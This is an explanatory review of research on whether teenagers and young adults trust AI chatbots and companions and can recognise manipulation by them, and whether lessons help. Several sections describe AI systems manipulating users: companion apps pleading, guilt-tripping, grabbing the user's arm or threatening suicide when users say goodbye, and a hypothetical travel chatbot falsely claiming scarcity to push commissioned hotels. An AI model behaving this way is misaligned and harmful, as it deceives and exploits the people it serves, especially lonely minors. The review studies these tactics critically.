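The census figure of about 32% is harder to reconcile with this. (The published figure is 37% of AI users, who were 86% of the children.) Discussing a problem is a broader category than getting support, and the census asked how often children did it, with "less than once a month" as one of the options, so it counted children who had tried it only once or twice. Only 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all the children, discussed their feelings with AI every week. Some of the difference may also reflect a real increase, since the census took place about six months after Pew's survey.

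### Younger teenagers are a little more trusting

Robb and Mann asked how much teenagers trusted "the information or advice from AI companions". Of all teenagers, 23% chose "quite a bit" or "completely", 27% chose "somewhat", and 50% chose "a little" or "not at all". The finding that half of teenagers distrust companions counts "a little" trust as distrust. It would be equally fair to say that half trust them at least somewhat.

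The 28% who had never used a companion were also asked this question. If none of them reported high trust, about 32% of users did. The figure for users is probably between 23% and 32%, because people who trust companions are more likely to try them.

High trust was more common at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at ages 15 to 17 (20%). The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant, but it can't be far above the threshold, since the margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each age group.

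In an experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds, described below, trust in a friendly chatbot also fell slightly with age. But age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust, so it is a poor guide to how much any one teenager trusts a chatbot.

If trust really does decline with age, maturity and schooling are the obvious explanations. But the younger teenagers were about 11 when ChatGPT came out and the oldest were about 15, so growing up with chatbots might itself make people more trusting. That would count against the idea that digital natives are better at recognizing manipulation. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

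None of these answers shows whether teenagers trust companions when they should. Researchers would have to show teenagers both good and bad advice to find out.

### Can AI tell true from false?

The 2026 census did include a short test of knowledge. It asked children whether three statements about AI were true or false.

| Statement | "True" | "False" | "Don't know" | Answer scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
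| Chatbots might use what you tell them to train or improve the AI | 71% | 9% | 20% | True |
| AI can tell the difference between true and false things | 42% | 35% | 23% | False |
| AI is responsible for the things it says | 40% | 32% | 28% | False |

Common Sense Media concludes that most children overestimate what AI can do. Even among those who said they knew "a lot" about how AI works, only 37% gave the expected answer to the statement about true and false.

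Whether that statement is true depends on how it is read, though. It is clearly wrong if it means that AI can always tell true from false, but it is right for a good chatbot and most everyday facts if it means that AI can do so much better than chance. A 16-year-old who has watched a chatbot correct a mistake in her chemistry homework has a decent reason to answer "probably true". The survey also defined AI broadly enough to include image generators, which do not judge whether anything is true. According to the census, its answers reflect "the current consensus", but there is no consensus on this statement because people can read it in two ways.

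The results also look much like response bias. More children chose "true" than "false" for all three statements, and they did well only where "true" was the expected answer. Some may agree with statements they are unsure about. Of the 35% who answered "false" to the statement about true and false, most chose "probably false", and only 10% of all the children were certain it was false.

A better item would be "Chatbots sometimes say false things as if they were true", because it has a definite answer. Research with middle schoolers gives clearer evidence of overtrust. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which some of them believed that a chatbot is always correct, which is false under any interpretation.

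### A friendly chatbot and a plain one

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested whether the way a chatbot talks affects how much adolescents trust it. The researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed them two short conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and a chatbot encourages the student to raise it with the group.

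The researchers had GPT-4.5 write the conversations in two styles. In the friendly version, the chatbot speaks as "I" and offers loyalty as well as advice, telling the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the plain version, it says that "AI doesn't experience feelings" and talks about what research shows and what many students feel. The two conversations were 175 and 179 words long.

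Adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Friendly style | Plain style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Adolescents trusted the friendly chatbot more, although its advice was much the same. The friendly style had its largest effect on how close they felt to the chatbot and its smallest on how much they trusted it.

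Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant once they adjusted for other characteristics (p = 0.08). But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so it would be unwise to conclude that users would think just as highly of a chatbot without the friendly talk.

It is also unclear what the adolescents disliked about the plain chatbot. It was honest about having no feelings, but it was also stiff and referred to itself in the third person. A chatbot could say it is a machine and still sound kind. The fictional student was also a little warmer in the friendly conversation and thanked the chatbot, which may have influenced readers. The researchers acknowledge that differences such as perceived warmth could have contributed to the result.

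Participants only read these conversations, which were about someone else's problem, and didn't chat with either program themselves. A 12-year-old who describes her own troubles and gets an answer within seconds might trust the friendly chatbot far more than these ratings suggest, but she might also find it repetitive after a few evenings.

Both trust ratings are above the middle of the scale, which seems to conflict with the survey, where half of teenagers reported little or no trust. The experiment's participants were younger and had just read a sensible answer to a mild problem, whereas the survey asked about companions in general. People often have a higher opinion of the example in front of them than of the category it belongs to. If teenagers do this with chatbots, a survey of general attitudes will make them look warier than they are in conversation.

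### Parents liked the friendly style too, but less

After reading both conversations, participants chose the chatbot they preferred. These figures exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither, including 31 adolescents.

| Preferred | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly style | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain style | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Most parents chose the friendly chatbot, although they were twice as likely as their children to prefer the one that was open about being a machine. But in Pew's survey, 58% of parents were not OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 18% were. Parents may object to the idea and still find a particular conversation reassuring, as their children seem to.

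The paper describes the parents' choice in two ways, once as the chatbot they preferred for their child and once as the one they would use themselves. A parent choosing for a child is thinking about safety, and would probably be more cautious than when choosing for themselves. If the parents chose for themselves, the result would be better evidence that the younger generation finds a chatbot's friendliness more appealing.

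Parents also rated their trust in both chatbots, but Kim and colleagues analyzed only the adolescents' ratings. Comparing parents' ratings with adolescents' would have been one of the few direct tests of whether digital natives are warier than their parents of a friendly chatbot.

An unusually high share of the parents in the sample (52%) said they had used a companion app such as Replika, and nearly all had used a chatbot. Families who take online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with AI than most, so parents in general may like the friendly style less.

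### Are lonely teenagers more trusting?

The adolescents who preferred the friendly chatbot had somewhat more difficult lives than those who preferred the plain one. The scores below come from standard questionnaires on which children in general average 50 and about two thirds score between 40 and 60.

| Average score | Preferred friendly style | Preferred plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
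| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

They also had poorer relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally. They scored a little higher on social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The preference had no clear link with depression.

Two thirds of those who chose a style picked the friendly one, so that group was bound to look fairly typical, and its average anxiety was within about a point of the norm. The children who preferred the plain style were the unusual group, because they were calmer than most children. There were only about 35 of them, so a few different answers could change the result. Troubled children may find a friendly chatbot more appealing, but the results fit equally well with the idea that secure children can do without one.

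The census had a larger sample and more direct questions about loneliness. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% said they would go to a chatbot before any person to discuss their feelings, compared with 7% of those who sometimes felt lonely and 3% of those who hardly ever or never did. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 22% agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do, compared with 8% of those who didn't find it hard at all.

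These are links with use and with feeling understood, which are not quite the same as trust. A boy whose classmates ignore him may be right that a chatbot follows what he says better than they do. He may also rely on it without trusting it, as some adults do. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' own accounts of AI, quotes one who felt "praised, empathized, and genuinely... appreciated" by chatbots, then decided it was "just artificial connection".

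The census also doesn't show why daily AI users were lonelier than children who used AI less than once a month or never (54% felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33%). Common Sense Media notes that lonely children may look for company in AI, time spent with AI may crowd out friends, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use.

Younger teenagers tend to trust AI companions more, and lonelier teenagers tend to use them more. These may be different groups, because older teenagers discuss their feelings with AI more than younger ones do. A 13-year-old who believes a companion's advice is more exposed to bad information, while a lonely 16-year-old who talks to one every night is more exposed to messages urging them to keep talking.

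### How wary is the wary majority?

One can read these findings as reassuring. Two thirds of teenagers find conversations with companions less satisfying than conversations with friends, and 80% of companion users spend more time with friends than with companions. If they wanted to discuss their feelings, 56% of children in the census said they would go first to an adult they trusted, 32% to a friend and only 5% to a chatbot. Robb and Mann think no teenager should use companions, but they still credit most teenagers with "a healthy skepticism".

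The figures for the minority are less reassuring. A third of companion users have taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person, and 10% of all teenagers find companions more satisfying to talk to than their friends. These percentages are a poor guide to harm when a few people do most of the talking, because a teenager who tried a companion once out of curiosity counts as much as one who talks to it for two hours a night. A company's attempts to prolong conversations will mostly reach the heavy user.

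Most teenagers are wary of AI companions, but a sizable minority aren't. Even the wary majority may be less protected than they seem. The survey asked about trust in "information or advice", and a companion can influence someone without offering either. For example, a girl who would never take medical advice from a chatbot may still find it hard to log off when it tells her that it will miss her.

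### What companions do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a character, and then say goodbye. They checked 200 replies from each app for attempts to make the user stay.

Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained such an attempt. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so a companion app can avoid this behavior.

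The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults only read a goodbye message and the companion's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

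| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Messages users then sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did, and people who read them rated all five as more manipulative. Hinting at one more thing worked best by far. People found it somewhat manipulative, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit the app, complain about it or hold the company liable. Spotting crude tactics, such as pleading, doesn't protect people from the most effective one.

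The hint kept people talking because it made them curious, while the other tactics often made people stay to object. People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. When one companion said it feared being left alone, the user replied, "You have been more than enough."

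Staying may have been easier in the experiment than in real life, because participants had set aside time for a paid study and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Even the most effective reply kept them for an average of only 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. But they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no detectable effect on the results, though it might with a companion that someone has talked to for a year.

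The participants were all adults, with average ages between 42 and 46, and De Freitas and colleagues did not compare younger and older ones. Teenagers could do better because many have dealt since childhood with apps that pressure them to stay, or worse if they care more about hurting someone's feelings.

The surveys of teenagers don't answer this either. In one, 34% of teenage companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, but the question covered everything from sexual remarks to strange jokes. Those who had never felt uncomfortable may not have encountered manipulation, or may not have recognized it.

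### Young people who notice and stay

Research from 2026 on younger users shows that people can see what an AI companion is doing and still respond to it. This research relies on interviews and online posts, so it can't show how common an experience is.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions at ages 18 to 25, and most also shared parts of their conversations. All of them are digital natives by any definition. The companions' messages repeatedly ended with another question, included requests for reassurance, and sometimes became possessive.

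One 20-year-old woman had an explanation for why her AI companion kept messaging her first. "That may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting," she said. She has persuasion knowledge in Friestad and Wright's sense, since she can name the persuader and the motive. But she also said that her companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while talking to her. When it repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, she kept swearing that she did.

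But six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews. One woman broke up with a character that criticized her clothes and threatened to kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her even though she knew the character wasn't a person. Another woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, and the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". The researchers recruited people in romantic relationships with AI, so their participants were probably more attached to their companions than most young users are.

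*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for minors, an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Some posters valued companions for comfort or for practicing relationships, while others described dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. People with a problem are more likely to post about it, so the posts surely contain more distress than a random sample of teenagers would. Even so, like the persuasion experiments with adults, they show that people can recognize a machine and still be influenced by it.

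In *CompanionSim* (2026), American users liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. This seems to contradict the experiment with adolescents, who trusted the chatbot that promised always to be there. The claims in *CompanionSim* may have been stronger, or the adolescents may have been easier to charm. Companion-like behavior as a whole put women off but had no significant effect on the ratings of the younger half of participants, so there is no sign here that younger people are more easily repelled.

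An experiment could help show whether teenagers recognize manipulation better than adults do. It would give both groups the same companion, end their conversations with the same farewells, and then ask what they thought the companion was trying to do. Trying to manipulate children is ethically problematic even in a study, though many of them already see mild tactics such as "You're leaving already?" every day.

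Lawmakers have begun to restrict these tactics. New York will ban a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 starting January 1, 2027, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) lists pretending to be a friend among the banned features. A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

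## Does using AI a lot teach people to recognize manipulation?

Many teenagers and young adults talk to chatbots every day. The idea that digital natives are better at recognizing manipulation by AI depends on this experience having taught them how, because being born in 2005 can't protect anyone by itself.

There is little evidence that using AI teaches people to recognize manipulation. Some people who often write with chatbots become very good at recognizing AI-written text, but experience with AI does not seem to predict who resists a chatbot's arguments. Short warnings and lessons have worked better, although some may only make people harder to persuade of anything.

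### What practice would have to teach

Using AI a lot can teach people to recognize manipulation only if they encounter it, find out afterwards that it was manipulation, and apply the lesson to new cases that look different. Heavy users probably encounter more of it, particularly on companion apps that try to stop people from leaving. Finding out is harder, because people usually don't notice when a chatbot has steered them toward a worse choice, whereas someone who falls for a phishing email may see money missing from a bank statement.

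For example, a man asks a travel chatbot for a hotel in Manhattan for three nights. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission from certain hotels and has instructed it to favor them. The chatbot recommends one at $195 a night and falsely adds that only one room is left at that price. It doesn't mention an equally good hotel two streets away for $160. He books at once, sleeps well and gives the chatbot five stars. He has paid $105 more than he needed to, but he can't learn that from the trip. He also can't discover that the claim about the last room was false, because he stopped looking when he read it. After ten pleasant stays like this, he will probably trust the chatbot more than he did at the start.

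Finding out only about the fakes one catches can be worse than getting no feedback at all. If someone scrolls past 100 AI-made pictures in a month and notices 40 of them, they take the other 60 for photographs. They caught 40% of the fakes, but as far as they know, they caught them all. Another year of scrolling may make them more confident but no better at spotting fakes.

### Experience with AI and AI-made faces

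*Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) tested whether experience with AI helps people spot AI-made faces. The three Vanderbilt University psychologists showed 250 American adults 75 pairs of faces, most for 1.5 seconds, and asked which face in each pair was real. Participants also answered seven questions about AI, such as how often they used it, how many years they had used it to make or alter images, and how well they could describe the signs of an AI-made picture.

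Experience made no detectable difference to scores on the face test. The correlation was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.10. Even if the true correlation were 0.10, experience would account for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

Object recognition, the ability to tell similar-looking things apart, was a better predictor. The researchers tested it with invented objects, such as shapes called Ziggerins, so that nobody had an advantage from having seen them before. Its correlation with face scores was only 0.22, but short tests are noisy. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that object recognition accounted for 14% to 23% of the differences in people's ability to spot the fakes. It also predicted scores in a second study of 250 people, while general intelligence did not.

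Chow and colleagues expect object recognition to be fairly resistant to training, so people are unlikely to learn it by spending time online. But most of the differences between people remain unexplained and could have other causes.

Nobody received training in the study described in Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, although Gauthier says there that the team was shocked that "even technology training did not help". The researchers only asked people about their experience, and combined actual use, confidence and self-rated knowledge into a single score. They also used faces from an early generator that people who make pictures with ChatGPT every day may never have encountered. In Kim and Kim's experiment with newer portraits, people who reported encountering AI more often did slightly better.

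Participants were all between 18 and 45, so the study can't compare them with older people. Chow and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 1,276 people. Younger participants in that experiment were better at detecting AI-made audio, but the age difference was much smaller for images. Familiarity with AI-made media did not predict success, so it probably doesn't explain the younger participants' advantage.

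### People who write with chatbots

The best evidence that using AI can teach a skill comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers to read 60 articles, half from publications such as the *New York Times* and half by GPT-4o, and to say which were AI-written.

| | Frequently write with AI (5 people) | Don't write with AI (4 people) |
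|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles called AI-written | 93% | 57% |
| Human-written articles called AI-written | 3% | 52% |
| Discrimination ability, d′ | 3.3 | 0.1 |

This difference is very large, and the researchers gave nobody any training or feedback. They first tested five people and found that one, who edited AI-written text every day, was nearly perfect. They then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. But nine people is a very small sample, and those who edit for a living may have been unusually careful readers before ChatGPT existed.

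The result fits the argument about feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that the draft is AI-written, so every session gives them a correctly labeled example. After a few hundred examples, an editor knows which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse. The group without this skill included people who used language models for other purposes, so using AI in general may not be enough to teach it.

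*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* tested whether feedback helps people recognize AI-written text. In this 2025 experiment, 254 Czech speakers judged pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by AI. Those who learned after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. They had started with mistaken ideas, for example about how stiff and how readable AI-written text is, and feedback helped correct these ideas.

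Chatbot users aren't told when an answer is manipulative. They know what kind of text they will get when they ask for a persuasive letter, but when they ask for a hotel recommendation, they don't know whether the answer serves their interests or somebody else's. Daily use can therefore teach people to recognize AI writing without making them better at noticing when it is used to manipulate them.

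Even skill at spotting AI-written text doesn't always carry over to new cases. When Russell and colleagues switched to a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro, four of the five frequent users still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, who relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, caught 17%. This person caught none of the articles that the researchers had altered to sound more human.

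### Using AI and understanding it

Familiarity with chatbots can even be associated with worse judgment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people answering questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who were more familiar with chatbots or trusted them more were less likely to reach the right answer, while those with more digital literacy were more likely to. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. Some participants seem to have agreed with the chatbot regardless of its answer, a form of response bias.

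These are correlations, and accuracy varied a lot from question to question. But they suggest that understanding helps people catch errors and familiarity does not.

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also found that students who knew more about programming were better at accepting a chatbot's good suggestions and rejecting its bad ones (a correlation of 0.37). Students who enjoy thinking hard were better at this too, to about the same extent. Knowing the subject probably helps because it lets students check whether a suggestion is right.

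The students who relied too much on the chatbot also tended to trust it more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44). If they had noticed the mistakes they were accepting, we would expect them to trust it less. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted which students would over-rely on it. However, students were partly aware of how much they had over-relied, and feedback might have built on that awareness.

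It is harder to tell whether knowledge of AI in particular protects people, because many studies ask participants to rate their own knowledge. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that such ratings don't match scores on objective tests. American children who said they knew a lot about AI also did poorly on one of the census's true-or-false questions about it. A digital native who is comfortable with AI may sincerely rate their AI literacy as high without knowing how a company could use a chatbot to influence them.

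### A short warning

If people rarely discover manipulation on their own, telling them about it may work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 American adults. In both, participants talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. It argued against their initial opinion, or in a random direction if they started near the middle.

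Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced and sometimes make honest mistakes. The warning also said that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasize one side of an issue.

Across the two experiments, the warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, one group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, so a general warning may be about as useful as one that includes the chatbot's goal.

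The absolute effect was small. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced that change by about 2 points (interval 0.7 to 3.4). That is a reduction of about a quarter, while the researchers' main estimate is about half (48%). The figures differ because the researchers averaged percentages in one analysis and points in the other, which gives different weight to each experiment and topic.

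Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. The interval runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7, so a large loss of trust is unlikely. This is encouraging, because a warning that worked only by scaring people away from AI would also deprive them of its benefits.

Participants read the warning just before the conversation and reported their opinions just after it. In everyday use, the same warning would appear at the top of every chat, and most people would soon stop reading it. The experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it extends beyond politics to shopping or to a companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user. A warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference when a chatbot promoted books, so the effect may well depend on the setting.

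### More discerning or only more resistant?

The experiments don't show whether warned participants recognized manipulation or just discounted everything the chatbot told them, because Orchinik and Rand did not compare misleading arguments with sound ones. They leave that comparison to future work and also suggest testing how warnings affect people when a chatbot persuades them of something beneficial.

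Their results give no sign that the warning worked better against some arguments than others. In the first experiment, the chatbot used facts with some participants and emotional appeals with others, and the second covered 15 topics, from the minimum wage to the death penalty. The percentage reduction did not vary detectably across topics or methods of persuasion. But the warning was about chatbots choosing facts selectively, so more discerning people would not necessarily discount emotional appeals more than facts.

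*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson against both good and bad requests. In the online tutorial, participants act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers, and choosing the response that will earn the higher reward. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

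The 274 American adults then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one helped them choose a hotel while favoring those labeled "Featured". The tutorial lowered the odds of giving money or choosing a featured hotel by 42%. If half of the control group had gone along with the chatbot, about 37% of the tutorial group would have done so. The uncertainty interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be tiny.

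People who took the tutorial were less likely to go along with each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for children, which looks more like general resistance than discernment. Among those who gave money, however, the tutorial group gave more on average to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61), as we would expect if they had become more discerning. These averages come from small groups, so neither pattern is firm.

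People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than the control group did, although it was steering them too. Perhaps they regarded the "Featured" label as honest. This result is a reason to worry that such lessons don't teach people to notice steering.

Experience with AI did not predict who went along with the chatbots in this experiment, just as it had not predicted who changed their minds in the trolley experiment. People who reported more experience with persuasion were slightly more likely to give in. They may have had more of that experience because they are easier to persuade.

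### Training people to spot AI-made faces

Lessons on AI-made faces show more clearly that people can catch more fakes without getting better at telling fake faces from real ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute tutorial in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. The tutorial pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline, then gave people ten practice faces with feedback. The researchers tested typical viewers and super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, and gave the tutorial to some participants in each group but not others.

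| | AI-made faces caught | Discrimination ability, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, no tutorial | 31% | −0.49 |
| Typical viewers, tutorial | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, no tutorial | 41% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognizers, tutorial | 64% | 0.74 |

The score of −0.49 means that untrained viewers did worse than chance, because they called real photographs fake more often than they called fake ones fake. The tutorial improved typical viewers' performance, but they still did no better than chance. Only the super-recognizers ended up with a useful skill. The researchers have not yet tested whether the tutorial's effect lasts.

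Earlier experiments with training had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one in which tips and feedback improved accuracy by about 10%. In another they describe, groups given three different kinds of training got about 60% right and an untrained group got 51%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Labeled examples don't always help either. For the bachelor's thesis *Is it AI?*, Ederer (2025) showed half of 193 participants 78 labeled pictures, alternating between photographs and AI-made images. Both halves then got 57.1% right on a test. Those who had seen the examples caught more AI-made images (59% against 47%) but recognized fewer photographs (56% against 68%), so the training only made them more likely to call any picture AI-made. This is a problem for a simple version of the feedback argument. Participants saw each labeled picture for five seconds, which may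 be too short, or people may need to guess before they see the answer.

Two newer programs teach people to judge the face as a whole instead of looking for flaws. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed 45 people's attention to qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable a face is. Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Practice alone did not explain the gains, based on the results of a separate group that took the test twice without training.

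Tina Seabrooke, Mansi Pattni and colleagues developed a similar program called DISCERN-AI. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, in which training raised participants' accuracy from below chance to above it. They were still above chance 20 days later, after a shortened version of the program. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the full training takes 15 to 20 minutes, and people caught more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes, so the training did not just make them more suspicious.

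The program works partly by reversing people's tendency to assume that familiar, well-proportioned faces are real. Years of seeing faces online evidently hadn't corrected this mistake, as we would expect if nobody told people which faces were fake.

Both programs used faces from the StyleGAN family of generators. Dawel's team still has to find out whether the skill transfers to other AI-made faces and how long it lasts, according to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). Lessons about one family of generators could go out of date much faster than teaching people why someone might want to deceive them.

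### A workshop for teenagers

Schools could provide the feedback that ordinary use doesn't give. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with students in grades 8 and 9, most aged 13 to 15. Students learned how language models produce text and why these models make mistakes. They then practiced predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer, and asking again if necessary.

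Two days later, the researchers gave six science problems to 76 students who had taken the workshop and 40 who hadn't. The students solved them with a chatbot's help, and each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Without telling the students, the researchers had left important information out of half of these questions, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

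| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was poor | 52% | 67% |
| Used the suggested question when it was good | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59% | 28% |

The difference in follow-up questions was large by the standards of classroom research (0.8 standard deviations). Workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and they gave modestly better final answers. They rejected more of the poor questions without clearly rejecting more of the good ones, which suggests better judgment. But the researchers could not confirm statistically that the workshop's effect differed between good and poor questions.

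The students' own ratings of their knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did. This is another reason to be careful with surveys in which teenagers describe themselves as skeptical.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 workshop students who missed the test, and if those were weaker students, the results overstate the workshop's benefit. The chatbot in the experiment was not set up to influence anyone, and a student who learns to notice an incomplete answer might still accept a complete, accurate answer that serves a company's interests.

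Some lessons for adolescents don't improve even the skill they teach. In Brown and Gummerum's experiment, practice with true and false headlines did not reliably change which webpages people trusted.

### Do lessons help one age group more?

These experiments provide little evidence on this. Orchinik and Rand don't report whether their warning worked better for younger or older adults. Gray and colleagues don't report age differences for their face tutorial either, although their paid participants were aged 18 to 60. Lyons and colleagues' survey offers the clearest comparison. Its ten tips for spotting false news helped older people no more than younger ones.

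Older people may gain more from training on faces, because they start from a lower level and seem to rely more on familiarity, which DISCERN-AI teaches people to treat as a warning sign. But a stronger habit may also be harder to change. Researchers could find out how much of the age gap a short lesson can close by giving the same 20-minute program to people in their twenties and their sixties and testing both groups before and after.
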